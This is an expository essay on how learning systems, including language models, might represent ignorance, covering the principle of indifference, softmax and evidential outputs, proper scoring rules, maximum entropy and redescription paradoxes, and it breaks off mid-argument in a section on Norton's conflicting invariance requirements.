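# How a learning system should represent its own ignorance

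## The question and the probability it needs

A learning system is a program that draws its predictions from data, such as a weather model, an image classifier or a chatbot. Such systems usually express uncertainty as probabilities, and many will eventually face a question on which they have no evidence. The *baseline of ignorance* is the state of belief, or the report, that is right for a system in that position. Early writers on probability, especially Pierre-Simon Laplace, found it obvious that without evidence every possibility should get the same probability. George Boole and John Venn objected in the nineteenth century, and statisticians, philosophers and machine-learning researchers still disagree.

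Two coins illustrate the disagreement. The system knows that the first coin is fair. The second has an unknown bias, so it may land heads every time, never, or at any rate in between, and nobody has tossed it yet. For each coin, the system gives a 50% probability of heads on the next toss.

The 50% for the fair coin is its known chance, while the 50% for the other coin comes from symmetry, since nothing in the evidence favours heads over tails. Someone who sees only the two numbers can't tell which coin is which, and might well care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) points out that it seems reasonable to prefer a bet on the fair coin. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, quote the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal "two quite different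 states of knowledge".

The arithmetic shows where the difference goes. Write α for a coin's chance of heads. For the second coin, suppose the system treats every α between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Its probability of heads is then the average of α over that range:

$$\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

For the fair coin, all the weight is on α = 1/2, and the average is 1/2 again. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman put it, the system's lack of knowledge has been "averaged out". Advocates of sets of probabilities take this as a reason to give up the single number, while its defenders think 50% was the right answer both times.

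### Why there is no blank answer

The system could not easily have declined to give a number. A classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, first computes a raw score for each class, and the score can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Here z_i is the score of option i. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 become roughly 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%.

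Subtracting 10 from every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels. If low scores for every class meant that nothing in the input supported any of them, softmax would remove that information, since four equal scores give 25% each whether they are high or low. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes an output layer that keeps it. The network produces the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities, instead of a single set. Parameters of (1, 1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100, 100) both average 25% per option, but the first distribution is spread evenly over all possible sets of probabilities, while the second is concentrated around that average.

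One can read an ordinary softmax network the same way, with the exponentiated scores as the parameters, and *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) proves that this reading is formally sound. Every such network therefore has a total amount of "evidence", which is the sum of these parameters. But training on the probabilities alone doesn't constrain this total, because the shift by 10 changes it without changing any of the probabilities.

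Language models use softmax too, over tokens, the word-pieces from which they build text. They can of course write "I don't know". But those words begin with a token, and that token competes for probability with all the tokens that would begin an answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the competition directly. They took the highest score among tokens that open an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that open a phrase such as "unsure" or "insufficient evidence". Across ten models and three sets of questions, the sign of this margin matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time. On questions that had no answer, the margin still favoured answering in 27% of cases, with averages from 11% for one model to 41% for another. (When a chatbot writes "50%", incidentally, that figure is also a piece of text, and it need not match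 the probabilities on the model's tokens.)

Designers can add an output for not knowing. *I Don't Know* (2024) adds a special token to the vocabulary and trains the model to move probability onto it wherever it would otherwise get the next token wrong. A model about to continue "Paris is the capital of" with "Germany" should produce the new token instead. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), models did better when the token came at the end of a response than at the start, apparently because by then they had most of their own answer to go on. The token is still one more option in the list, so its probability and those of the other tokens still sum to one.

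More radical designs drop the requirement that the numbers assigned to individual outcomes sum to 1. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, built a network that outputs belief functions over sets of classes, so it can put weight on "cat or dog" without dividing it between the two. *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (2026) has a forecaster give each outcome a degree of possibility between 0 and 1. If the most plausible outcome reaches only 0.3, the forecast shows the remaining 0.7 as ignorance.

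### Chance, ignorance and entropy

Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the matter itself, and *epistemic* uncertainty comes from the system's lack of knowledge. The lecture slides *SIPTA Summer School* (Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale, 2026) treat aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible because it is a property of the process that generates the data, while more information can in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty. The fair coin has only aleatoric uncertainty, and the unknown coin has both. After a thousand tosses of the unknown coin, an observer would know its bias well, but the next toss would be as random as ever, as *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) explains with a similar coin.

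Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example of purely epistemic uncertainty is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss, but can look it up in a dictionary (it means head). They also warn that the distinction between epistemic uncertainty and chance depends on how the problem is described. Two classes may overlap heavily when a system measures one feature of each case but separate cleanly when it measures two, so what looked like chance was partly due to a missing measurement.

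Which kind a system has may not matter if the system must answer now, as Bayesians often say. It matters more when the system can refuse to answer, wait, or look something up.

The usual measure of how uncertain a distribution is, Shannon *entropy*, doesn't register the difference. Its formula is

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and greatest when the options share it equally. For four equal options it is ln 4, about 1.386. The 61-22-8-8 distribution has an entropy of about 1.05. The next toss has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.693, for both coins, so entropy can't identify the unknown coin. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that entropy describes the shape of a distribution and reflects aleatoric uncertainty more than epistemic uncertainty.

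Many machine-learning researchers go further and hold that softmax outputs can't reveal epistemic uncertainty. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects a page of such statements. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) offers a similar theorem. Its premise is that once a model's weights and settings are fixed, the entropy of its next token depends only on the text so far. The paper concludes that entropy is independent of whether that text lies inside or outside the training data. The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a quantity that depends only on the text can still tend to be higher on unfamiliar text. It follows only that nothing in the formula forces entropy to rise on such text. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that the scores do carry some signal. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question at random, their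 margin ranked the pair correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Calibration and scores

There are two standard ways to check probabilities against what happens. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events to which it gives 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone does not show knowledge. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, observe that a forecast that just repeats the local historical record is calibrated by construction. Such a forecast often lacks *sharpness*, their word for how concentrated the probabilities are.

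A *scoring rule* grades each forecast once the outcome is in. Choosing one takes some care. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, from a website that hosts forecasting questions, considers the obvious rule of awarding a forecaster the probability that it gave to the true outcome. Let the question be whether a fair die will land on six. Answering honestly, with 17%, earns 0.72 on average. Answering 5% earns 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under a *proper* scoring rule, a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what it believes. In the notation of Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, S(P, Q) is the average penalty for reporting P when one believes Q, and a rule is proper if

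$$S(Q, Q) \le S(P, Q)$$

for every P and Q. If equality holds only when P = Q, the rule is strictly proper, and any other report has a worse expected score.

Two strictly proper rules dominate in practice. The *logarithmic score*, or log loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the option that happened. Meteorologists also call it the ignorance score. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the *Brier score*. It codes the option that happened as 1 and the others as 0, then sums the squared differences between these values and the forecast probabilities. The score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for putting probability 1 on an option that did not happen.

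For an even forecast over four options, the log loss is −ln(1/4) = ln 4, about 1.386. The Brier score is (0.75)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75. Here is how that compares with bolder forecasts (lower is better):

| Forecast (%) | Log loss, favourite right | Log loss, favourite wrong | Brier, favourite right | Brier, favourite wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 (no favourite) | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
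| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.357 | 2.303 | 0.12 | 1.32 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.030 | 4.605 | 0.001 | 1.92 |

The even forecast gets the same score whatever happens. A system that picks a favourite at random and gives it 70% will be right a quarter of the time and average a log loss of about 1.82, which is worse than the even forecast's. The even forecast's log loss equals its entropy, because entropy is the log loss that a forecaster expects from its own forecast.

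Some authors define the Brier score for yes-or-no questions with a single squared term, which halves the score. A 50% forecast then scores 0.25 instead of the 0.5 that Brier's own sum gives. Published figures are directly comparable only if they use the same version.

### Three things that people call a baseline

People use "baseline" for three different things in this area, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

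A *predictive distribution* is the set of probabilities that a system gives to the next observation, or to the possible answers to one question. The 50% for each coin is an example. A *prior* is a distribution over unknown quantities or hypotheses that the system holds before it uses the data at hand. In the coin calculation, the prior was a distribution over α, flat for the unknown coin and a single spike for the fair one. These priors gave the same predictive distribution for the first toss, but their predictions differ after one toss. If each coin lands heads, the spike doesn't move, and the system still gives 50% for the fair coin. The flat distribution shifts towards coins that favour heads, so the probability of heads on the unknown coin's next toss rises to 2/3. "Ignorance means equal probabilities" can therefore be a claim about one toss or a claim about α, and a person could accept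 the first and reject the second.

A forecast's grade also depends on the reference point it is compared with. Metaculus gives a Baseline score of 0 to anyone who puts the same probability on every outcome, and 100 to a perfect forecast of a multiple-choice question. Weather forecasters generally use climatology, the historical frequency of each outcome, as the reference and report a *skill score*, the fraction by which their forecast's penalty is lower than the reference's. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) grades its forecasts this way.

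A forecast's measured skill depends on the reference it is compared with. Brier's paper lists ten real forecasts of rain or no rain, with a score of 0.19. An even forecast would have scored 0.5, which gives the forecasts a skill of 62%. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, which lowers the skill of the same forecasts to about 55%. Neither reference is necessarily what an ignorant system should believe. The 30% was known only afterwards, and Brier notes that a working forecaster would have to estimate it from past records.

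### The rival accounts

The oldest account, the principle of indifference, gives options equal probability when there is no reason to favour one over another. Objective Bayes, a programme in statistics, derives the prior from a formal rule instead of personal opinion. Other theorists represent ignorance by a credal set, a set of probability distributions that together make up one state of belief. For the unknown coin, the set can include every chance of heads from 0 to 1. A fourth account takes the right baseline to be the base rate, which is how often each option occurs in the relevant population or training data. Some philosophers hold that ignorance need not be represented by a probability at all. One of them, John Norton, has described a case in which he thinks no probabilistic attitude is reasonable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

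## The case for equal probabilities

If there is no reason to think any of K options more likely than another, the principle of indifference gives each a probability of 1/K, which is the *uniform distribution*. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave Laplace's idea its present name in 1921. Its defenders base their arguments on symmetry, entropy, caution about error and what balanced evidence supports. All these arguments start from a fixed list of options, and a different list can lead to different probabilities.

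### Swapping the labels

Suppose a prize is behind one of three doors, and a system knows nothing else. Swapping the labels on doors 1 and 2 doesn't change the system's information, because it knows the same things about both doors. If its probabilities depend only on its information, the swap can't change them either, so doors 1 and 2 must have the same probability. The same reasoning applies to any other pair, so all three probabilities are equal. Since they sum to one, each is 1/3, and with K doors each would be 1/K.

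The physicist E. T. Jaynes revived this way of thinking in the twentieth century. He treated it as a matter of consistency, in that someone with the same information about two problems should assign the same probabilities in both. Swanson (2024) points out in *The Principles of Probability* that ordinary probability theory has no rigorous version of the principle, and constructs a formal logic that does. Swanson's version permutes the logic's symbols where the informal argument swaps labels.

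The proof is valid, so any objection must be to its premises. One premise is that the system has the same information about every option. Dmitri Gallow's *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* distinguishes two versions of the principle that treat this premise differently. Keynes and the philosopher Roger White hold that options deserve equal belief when the evidence about them is symmetric, but not that a lack of evidence is enough to make them symmetric. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has defended the stronger claim that a system without evidence should spread its belief equally over every possibility it recognises. The weaker version is easier to defend but less useful to a designer, who still has to find out which options are symmetric.

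The argument also assumes that the system's state of belief is a single probability distribution. The system could instead hold the vacuous credal set, which contains every distribution over the doors. Swapping two labels turns each distribution in the set into one that is also in the set, so the set doesn't change. Symmetry therefore rules out assigning 70% to door 1 on a hunch, but it doesn't rule out declining to pick a distribution, which people may prefer if they want their state of belief to show how little evidence they have.

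### Maximum entropy

In 1957 Jaynes proposed a more general rule. The system should choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that fit what it knows. A distribution with lower entropy is more concentrated, and Jaynes thought the extra concentration would amount to information the system doesn't have.

When the system knows only the list of options, the rule gives equal probabilities. To see this, move a tiny amount of probability ε from option i to option j. The entropy changes by approximately

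$$\varepsilon\,(\ln p_i - \ln p_j)$$

which is positive whenever option i has the higher probability. So as long as any two options differ, evening them out raises the entropy, and it can't rise further once they are all equal.

That only repeats the result of the symmetry argument. The gain comes with partial information, as in Jaynes's example of a die. Someone has thrown the die many times and reports an average of 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5. The problem is to assign probabilities to the faces for the next throw. The symmetry argument no longer applies, because the reported average breaks the symmetry between high and low faces. Giving 50% each to 4 and 5 would fit the report, but it would also treat the other four faces as impossible, and nothing in the report suggests that.

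The maximum can be found by considering only changes that keep the average at 4.5. Take 2ε of probability from face k, and give ε to each of its neighbours. The entropy then changes by

$$\varepsilon\,(2\ln p_k - \ln p_{k-1} - \ln p_{k+1})$$

At the maximum this must be zero, since otherwise the change or its reverse would increase the entropy. Hence p_k/p_{k−1} equals p_{k+1}/p_k, so that each face is more probable than the one before it by the same factor. A factor of about 1.449 produces the required average:

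| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5.4% | 7.9% | 11.4% | 16.5% | 24.0% | 34.7% |

The entropy of this distribution is about 1.61, compared with 0.69 for the bet on 4 and 5 alone and 1.79 for a fair die. If the reported average had been 3.5, the factor would have been 1 and every face would have had probability 1/6.

In 1962 Graham Wallis suggested to Jaynes an argument for maximising entropy, rather than some other measure of spread, that doesn't rely on the concept of information. Wallis imagined cutting the probability into many equal units, scattering them at random over the options, and throwing away any result that conflicts with what is known. With six units and three options, 90 arrangements put two units on each option, 60 put three on the first, two on the second and one on the third, and only one puts all six on the first. As the units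 get smaller, the most common result that fits what is known approaches the maximum-entropy distribution. This explains why entropy is the quantity to maximise, but it is a weaker defence of indifference, because scattering the units at random assumes that each is equally likely to land on any option, which is the equality in dispute.

### The conflict with Bayesian updating

A Bayesian system normally learns by *conditionalisation*. It discards the possibilities that new evidence excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one again. In 1979 the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that maximum entropy can conflict with this rule.

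A standard example uses a die with an average of 3.5, so maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6. The system then learns that the latest throw came up odd. Conditionalisation gives 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each. If the system instead maximises entropy again, adding the odd result as a constraint while keeping the average of 3.5, it gets 21.6% for 1, 31.8% for 3 and 46.6% for 5, because the three odd faces can average 3.5 only if 5 is more likely than 1.

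This version of the objection is fairly easy to answer. The figure of 3.5 was an average over all throws, and there is no reason to expect the odd throws to have the same average. If the system drops that constraint for the throw in question, maximum entropy gives 1/3 to each odd face and the disagreement disappears.

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony had found a harder case in 1971, in which the system learns the average itself. Before it learns anything, it gives "3 or 4" a probability of 1/3. If it learns that the average is 4.5, this probability falls to about 28% (see the table). An average of 2.5 lowers it by the same amount, and every other average except 3.5 also lowers it. A system that conditionalises can't have a probability that might fall but can't rise, because its present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. The system here could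 meet this requirement only by being certain from the start that the average will be 3.5, which would be odd for an ignorant system.

In *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, Williamson (2009) accepts that conditionalisation and maximum entropy can conflict, and faults conditionalisation. Williamson thinks a system should work out its probabilities from its total evidence each time, so its earlier probabilities place no special constraint on its later ones. In *U-Phil*, a short restatement, Williamson (2012) says that conditionalisation can fail in four ways and prefers maximum entropy wherever the two disagree.

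This reply is a problem for anyone who grades beliefs with proper scoring rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* sets out a theorem by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace about a system that knows which pieces of evidence it might receive. Under any strictly proper measure of accuracy, the system expects updating plans that conditionalise, and only those, to do best. A system that plans to maximise entropy instead of conditionalising therefore expects to be less accurate than it could be. Williamson could answer that the theorem applies only if the system already had probabilities for the averages it might hear about, and a system that had thought only about the faces of the die had none.

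One compromise, close to how Jaynes himself described the division of labour, is to assign the prior by maximum entropy and then update it with Bayes' theorem. The two rules then never apply to the same piece of evidence, though somebody has to decide whether a reported average counts as background for the prior or as data. The conflict between the rules gives no reason to abandon equal probabilities as the starting point, but it casts doubt on Jaynes's extension of them to partial information, which was the main attraction of his rule over plain symmetry.

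### Limiting the worst loss

One can also defend equal probabilities without any claim about what the evidence supports, by asking how badly a forecast could turn out. Under the log loss, the proof takes two lines:

1. The uniform forecast has a loss of ln K whichever option happens.
2. Any other forecast gives some option less than 1/K, and if that option happens, the loss is greater than ln K.

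So the uniform forecast has the smallest possible worst case. (Minimising the worst-case *regret*, which is the loss in excess of what some rival forecaster suffers, is a different criterion and can favour a different prior.)

The result doesn't depend on the logarithm. Write U for the uniform forecast and take any strictly proper rule that treats the options alike, so that U gets the same penalty c whatever happens. Someone who believes U expects a worse penalty from any other report P:

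$$S(P, U) > S(U, U) = c$$

The left-hand side is the unweighted average of P's penalties over the K options. If that average is above c, at least one of the penalties must be above c.

Pettigrew turned this into an argument about belief. The argument belongs to epistemic utility theory, a programme that treats accuracy as the goal of belief and studies which beliefs would be rational to choose given that goal. In the abstract of a talk, *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference*, Pettigrew argues that people without evidence who depart from equal probabilities "risk greater inaccuracy than they need to". The argument relies on the *minimax* decision rule, which is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

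Minimax is extremely cautious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a choice between two gifts. One pays £2 for certain, and the other pays £1 if the number of stars is even and £1,000,000 if it is odd. Almost anyone would take the second, but minimax forbids it. In a later book draft, *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2021), Pettigrew rejects his earlier argument on the grounds that the rule demands "an excess of caution".

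The replacement rule ranks the possible outcomes of a choice from best to worst and gives each rank a weight. Cautious people put more weight on the worse outcomes. Suppose there are two options, and someone puts 3/4 of the weight on the better outcome and 1/4 on the worse. Pettigrew shows that exactly two priors are then best: 75% for one option and 25% for the other, or the reverse. Under log loss, each of these has a weighted loss of 0.562, compared with 0.693 for the even prior.

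Swapping the labels turns one of these lopsided priors into the other, and the person is indifferent between them. So the person can treat the labels symmetrically and still adopt a lopsided prior. The symmetry proof therefore depends on the further assumption that the same information permits only one distribution. Pettigrew now rejects that assumption, and holds that people with no evidence may rationally start from different priors if they differ in how much risk they are willing to take.

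The argument requires some resistance to gambling, but much less caution than minimax. Whenever someone gives the worse outcomes at least as much weight as the better ones, the weighted penalty of a prior is at least as large as its plain average, and the plain average already favours U. But a plain average gives each option the same weight, so at the least cautious end of this range the argument comes close to assuming indifference. A more basic objection comes from the view, held by many philosophers, that only evidence should settle what one believes. If that view is right, a preference for safety is the wrong kind of reason for believing a probability of 1/K, even if it is a good reason for reporting one.

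Wayne Myrvold's *Learning is a Risky Business* (2017) raises the separate problem that equal probabilities in the form Pettigrew defended make it impossible to learn from experience. For example, if every sequence of coin tosses is equally probable, the chance of heads on the next toss is still 50% after ten heads in a row. In the published version of the book, Pettigrew (2022) replies that such priors are allowed but no longer required.

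### When the evidence favours neither side

Roger White defended equal probabilities in 2010 by arguing that if the evidence supports one option no more than another, being more confident of the first favours it for no reason. Unequal confidence looks arbitrary in his examples, which include prizes behind doors and detectives with equally good cases against their suspects.

The usual objection to the principle of indifference is that it contradicts itself. *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference and Against the Wide Interval View* (Wilcox, 2019) gives the example of a marble of unknown colour. If the options are "green" and "not green", the probability of green is 1/2. If they are "green", "red" and "neither", it is 1/3.

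White answers that the mistake lies in judging the evidence to be balanced, before any probabilities are assigned. If the evidence were balanced between green and not green, and also between green and red, it would have to be balanced between red and not green. But "not green" covers red and every other colour except green, so it must be better supported than red alone. At least one of the two claims of balance is therefore false, and one can give it up while still holding that balanced evidence calls for equal belief.

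I find nothing wrong with the logic if "balanced" means equally supported.

Critics reply that evidence can favour neither option without supporting them equally, because its support for the two may be incomparable. Incomparability isn't transitive. Green may be incomparable with both red and "not green", even though "not green" is clearly better supported than red. White's reasoning then fails, and it's no longer obvious that equal belief is the right response. Christopher Meacham's *Impermissive Bayesianism* also concludes that the defence fails.

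Even if White is right about unequal confidence, someone could respond to balanced evidence by having no definite confidence at all. The philosopher Mark Kaplan recommends this for an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportions, where he thinks the state of belief should include every probability of black from 0 to 1. Wilcox calls this the wide interval view and tests it with two urns. Every ball in the first is black or white, and every ball in the second is one of ten colours, including black and white. You don't know the proportions in either urn, so the second might contain only orange balls. If you draw one ball from each urn, should you be less confident that the second ball is black than that the first is?

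Wilcox thinks you should be more confident of drawing a black ball from the first urn than from the second, and that you would presumably bet on the first if black won you a million dollars. The principle of indifference supports this preference because it gives black a probability of 1/2 in the first urn and 1/10 in the second. The wide interval view can't explain the preference with its ranges, since it gives black the same range, from 0 to 1, in both urns.

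This is a problem for anyone who advocates the widest intervals, but it supports less than the full principle. The intuition is only that more options should mean less confidence in each, and probabilities of 60% and 20% for black would satisfy it as well as 50% and 10%. The intuition may also draw on experience of how people fill urns, even though Wilcox stipulates that we have no such knowledge. Wilcox admits that the argument offers little to anyone who doesn't share the intuition, and limits the conclusion to cases with a uniquely correct, finite list of options. The ten colours are meant to be such a list, but there may not be one for the marble.

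## How equal probabilities change when the options are redescribed

The marble of unknown colour was green with probability 1/2 on one list of options and 1/3 on another. Keynes discussed several cases of this kind in 1921. In one, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we know nothing else about him. If we give the three options equal probabilities, France gets 1/3. But Ireland and Great Britain together make up the British Isles, so we could also list the options as France and the British Isles. We have no reason to favour either of these, so France gets 1/2.

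The two answers differ only because the options were described differently, not because anyone learned more about the man. *Redescription* means listing or measuring the same possibilities differently, by splitting, merging or rescaling them. A spread that is even over one list is usually uneven over another, so critics conclude that an even spread is an opinion like any other. Giving 1/3 to France means thinking the man twice as likely to come from the British Isles as from France, and the only basis for that opinion is how the options were listed.

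### Wine and water

Preferring the more detailed description, such as the list of three countries, doesn't always solve the problem. Norton's *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008) shows this with an example adapted from the mathematician Richard von Mises. A glass holds a mixture of water and wine. All we know is that the ratio of water to wine, x, lies between 1/2 and 2. How probable is it that the glass holds no more water than wine, so that x is at most 1?

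Suppose we spread probability evenly over x. The whole range has length 1.5, and the part up to 1 has length 0.5, so the answer is 1/3. Someone else might describe the same glass by the ratio of wine to water, y = 1/x, which also lies between 1/2 and 2. The glass holds no more water than wine exactly when y is at least 1, and that part of the range has length 1. An even spread over y gives 2/3:

$$P(x \le 1) = \frac{1 - 0.5}{2 - 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad P(y \ge 1) = \frac{2 - 1}{2 - 0.5} = \frac{2}{3}$$

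Norton chose the range so that swapping the words "wine" and "water" in one description produces the other. Any feature that might be a reason to choose x is therefore also a reason to choose y.

If our information about x is just like our information about y, the two should have the same distribution. But if either one is uniform, the other isn't, so neither should be uniform. A density for x proportional to 1/x gives x and y the same distribution, and gives the event a probability of 1/2. Infinitely many other densities also do both, but they give different probabilities to almost every other event.

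Similar cases arise in geometry. In 1889 Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are uniform on the circumference, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is uniform, and 1/4 if its midpoint is uniform over the disc.

Maximum entropy doesn't help with such quantities, because the sum in the entropy formula becomes an integral whose value depends on the scale. The even spread over x has an entropy of ln 1.5, about 0.41, but the same belief written as a distribution over y has an entropy of about 0.09. Maximising entropy gives a uniform distribution over whichever variable is used, x or y. Somebody therefore has to choose the scale first, and the invariance rules of Jaynes and the statistician Harold Jeffreys were meant to provide a way to choose it.

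### Wordings and meanings

Language models spread their probability over strings of text, and several strings can give the same answer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10". Suppose a model has no idea what a pen costs and gives 25% to each of "10 cents", "$0.10", "ten cents" and "5 cents". This distribution is even over strings, with an entropy of 1.386, but over prices it puts 75% on ten cents and 25% on five, with an entropy of 0.562. To be even over the two prices, the model would have to give 50% to "5 cents" and about 17% to each of the other strings.

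*Semantic entropy*, a measure that Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024, tries to count prices instead of strings. It works in four steps, which *CoE* (2026) sets out:

1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A second model compares the answers in pairs. Two answers belong to the same group if each one entails the other.
3. A program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, after adjusting them for length.
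4. It then computes the entropy of the groups' probabilities.

Some companies don't reveal their models' probabilities. For these models, the program can use the share of answers that fall in each group, as *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

This gives a better list of options, but somebody still has to supply it. Liang and colleagues point out that the test of whether two answers mean the same comes from outside the model. A different test can produce different groups and so a different entropy. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared several grouping methods with a human rater's judgement. One method, which groups answers by the distance between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning), agreed with the rater on about 80% of pairs. Even on questions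 where the rater saw only one meaning, it separated about a fifth of the pairs, so it would have reported uncertainty where the rater saw none.

Keynes's example of the man from the British Isles shows why grouping answers is hard. "He is from Ireland" entails "he is from the British Isles", but the reverse doesn't hold, so a test that requires entailment in both directions puts these answers in different groups. A model that gave each answer half the time would get the entropy of a coin toss, although the answers can both be true.

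Some newer methods group answers differently or don't sort them into separate groups at all. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal (2026) replace the entailment test with clusters of embeddings. They report competitive performance and argue that people can inspect these clusters more easily than a second model's outputs. Kernel Language Entropy, one of the methods in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation*, connects answers by links of different strengths and computes an entropy for the whole network. "Ireland" and "the British Isles" would get a weaker link than two answers that entail each other.

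Better grouping can't turn semantic entropy into a measure of knowledge. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with five sampled answers per question. Average semantic entropy was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the incorrect one had the higher entropy only about 58% of the time, little better than guessing. Models pick up the misconceptions from people and repeat them confidently. Liang and colleagues show the same problem with a mathematics question on which a small model's sampled answers agreed but were wrong, although its internal state showed signs of uncertainty. *CoE* adds that several models can each have low semantic entropy while giving different answers.

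### Choosing the right list

The paradoxes would disappear if one list of options were the right one. Keynes wanted to allow the principle only for options that don't divide further. This rules out the two-way split between France and the British Isles, because the British Isles divide into Ireland and Great Britain. But France also divides into regions, and regions into towns, so the rule excludes the three-way split too. In the glass example, no interval of ratios meets Keynes's condition, because every interval divides into smaller ones.

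The statisticians Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman make a more practical suggestion: using scientific judgement to choose a level of detail that makes sense for the problem. This is reasonable, but it requires knowing something about the problem. Norton replies that even if there is a reason to prefer one list, a system could be ignorant of it, and the paradox would return.

Even where a finest list exists, giving its entries equal probabilities can produce absurd results. Häggström, in *How objective is objective Bayesianism*, considers an image of a million by a million pixels, each either black or white. Giving every possible image the same probability is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each pixel. A system that does this is practically certain that the image will look uniformly grey, which hardly resembles ignorance. If the system is then shown that three quarters of the image are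 pure black, it remains practically certain that the last quarter is grey. This is the same failure to learn that Myrvold found with coin tosses.

Williamson gives a different reason for trusting a list. He argues that the language we use is itself evidence. If a language has dozens of words for snow, that is evidence of where its speakers live, and they do better to spread their belief over the kinds of weather it distinguishes than over those in an arbitrary language. Häggström, reviewing Williamson's book on objective Bayesianism, calls this argument "feeble", since the world also affects our dreams and prejudices, and nobody would put those straight into a calculation.

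The review also shows that the recommended probability can depend on vocabulary. In its example, a doctor knows only that the probability of a disease, given the patient's symptoms, lies between 0.1 and 0.4. Williamson recommends 0.4, because it comes closest to an even split between "ill" and "healthy". If the doctor divides "healthy" into "susceptible" and "immune", the recommendation falls to 1/3, because an even split over three options is now within the permitted range. Häggström notes that enough further distinctions could move it anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4.

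Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* gives Williamson better support. It begins with an object about which we know nothing. If the language has only the statement "it is colourful", maximum entropy gives that statement a probability of 1/2. Suppose instead that the language has separate statements for red, blue and green, and "colourful" means that at least one of them is true. Seven of the eight combinations of true and false make the object colourful, so the probability is 7/8.

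Halpern and Koller asked whether any method of inference could avoid this. They proved that a method that never depends on how we represent the problem, and also ignores irrelevant information, can do essentially nothing beyond logical deduction. It could conclude only that the probability of the object being "colourful" lies between 0 and 1. They suggested a compromise in which the language determines which redescriptions count. An inference method might have to give the same answers when "red, blue or green" replaces "colourful", but not when "sparrow" replaces "red".

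So anyone who wants a definite number from no evidence has to let that number depend on the language used to describe the options, but this doesn't make the language good evidence about the question. Williamson's argument is plausible for people who have talked about snow for centuries. It is much less plausible for the pen, because the three ways of writing "ten cents" reflect how people write prices and have nothing to do with what this pen costs. A defender could say that prices are the appropriate language here, but knowing that requires some understanding of the question.

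### Is the question badly posed?

Jaynes thought the trouble might lie in the question. He argued that if a problem leaves a detail unspecified, such as the unit of measurement, the solution must stay the same when that detail changes. In 1973 he acknowledged that the wine and water problem may leave so much unspecified that no solution can meet this requirement for every such detail. In his last book, published in 2003, he dismisses "complete initial ignorance" as too vague to define a mathematical problem. Norton considers this circular, because the only reason for calling the question vague is that the method can't answer it.

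Norton also proves that the requirements really can conflict. Take a quantity x about which we know only that it lies between 0 and 1. We could just as well describe it by

$$u = 1 - x \qquad \text{or by} \qquad v = 1 - \sqrt{2x - x^2}$$

Both u and v fall from 1 to 0 as x rises from 0 to 1, and applying either formula twice returns the original x. Each therefore gives a description that mirrors the original, as in the wine and water problem, so our distribution should be the same for x, u and v.

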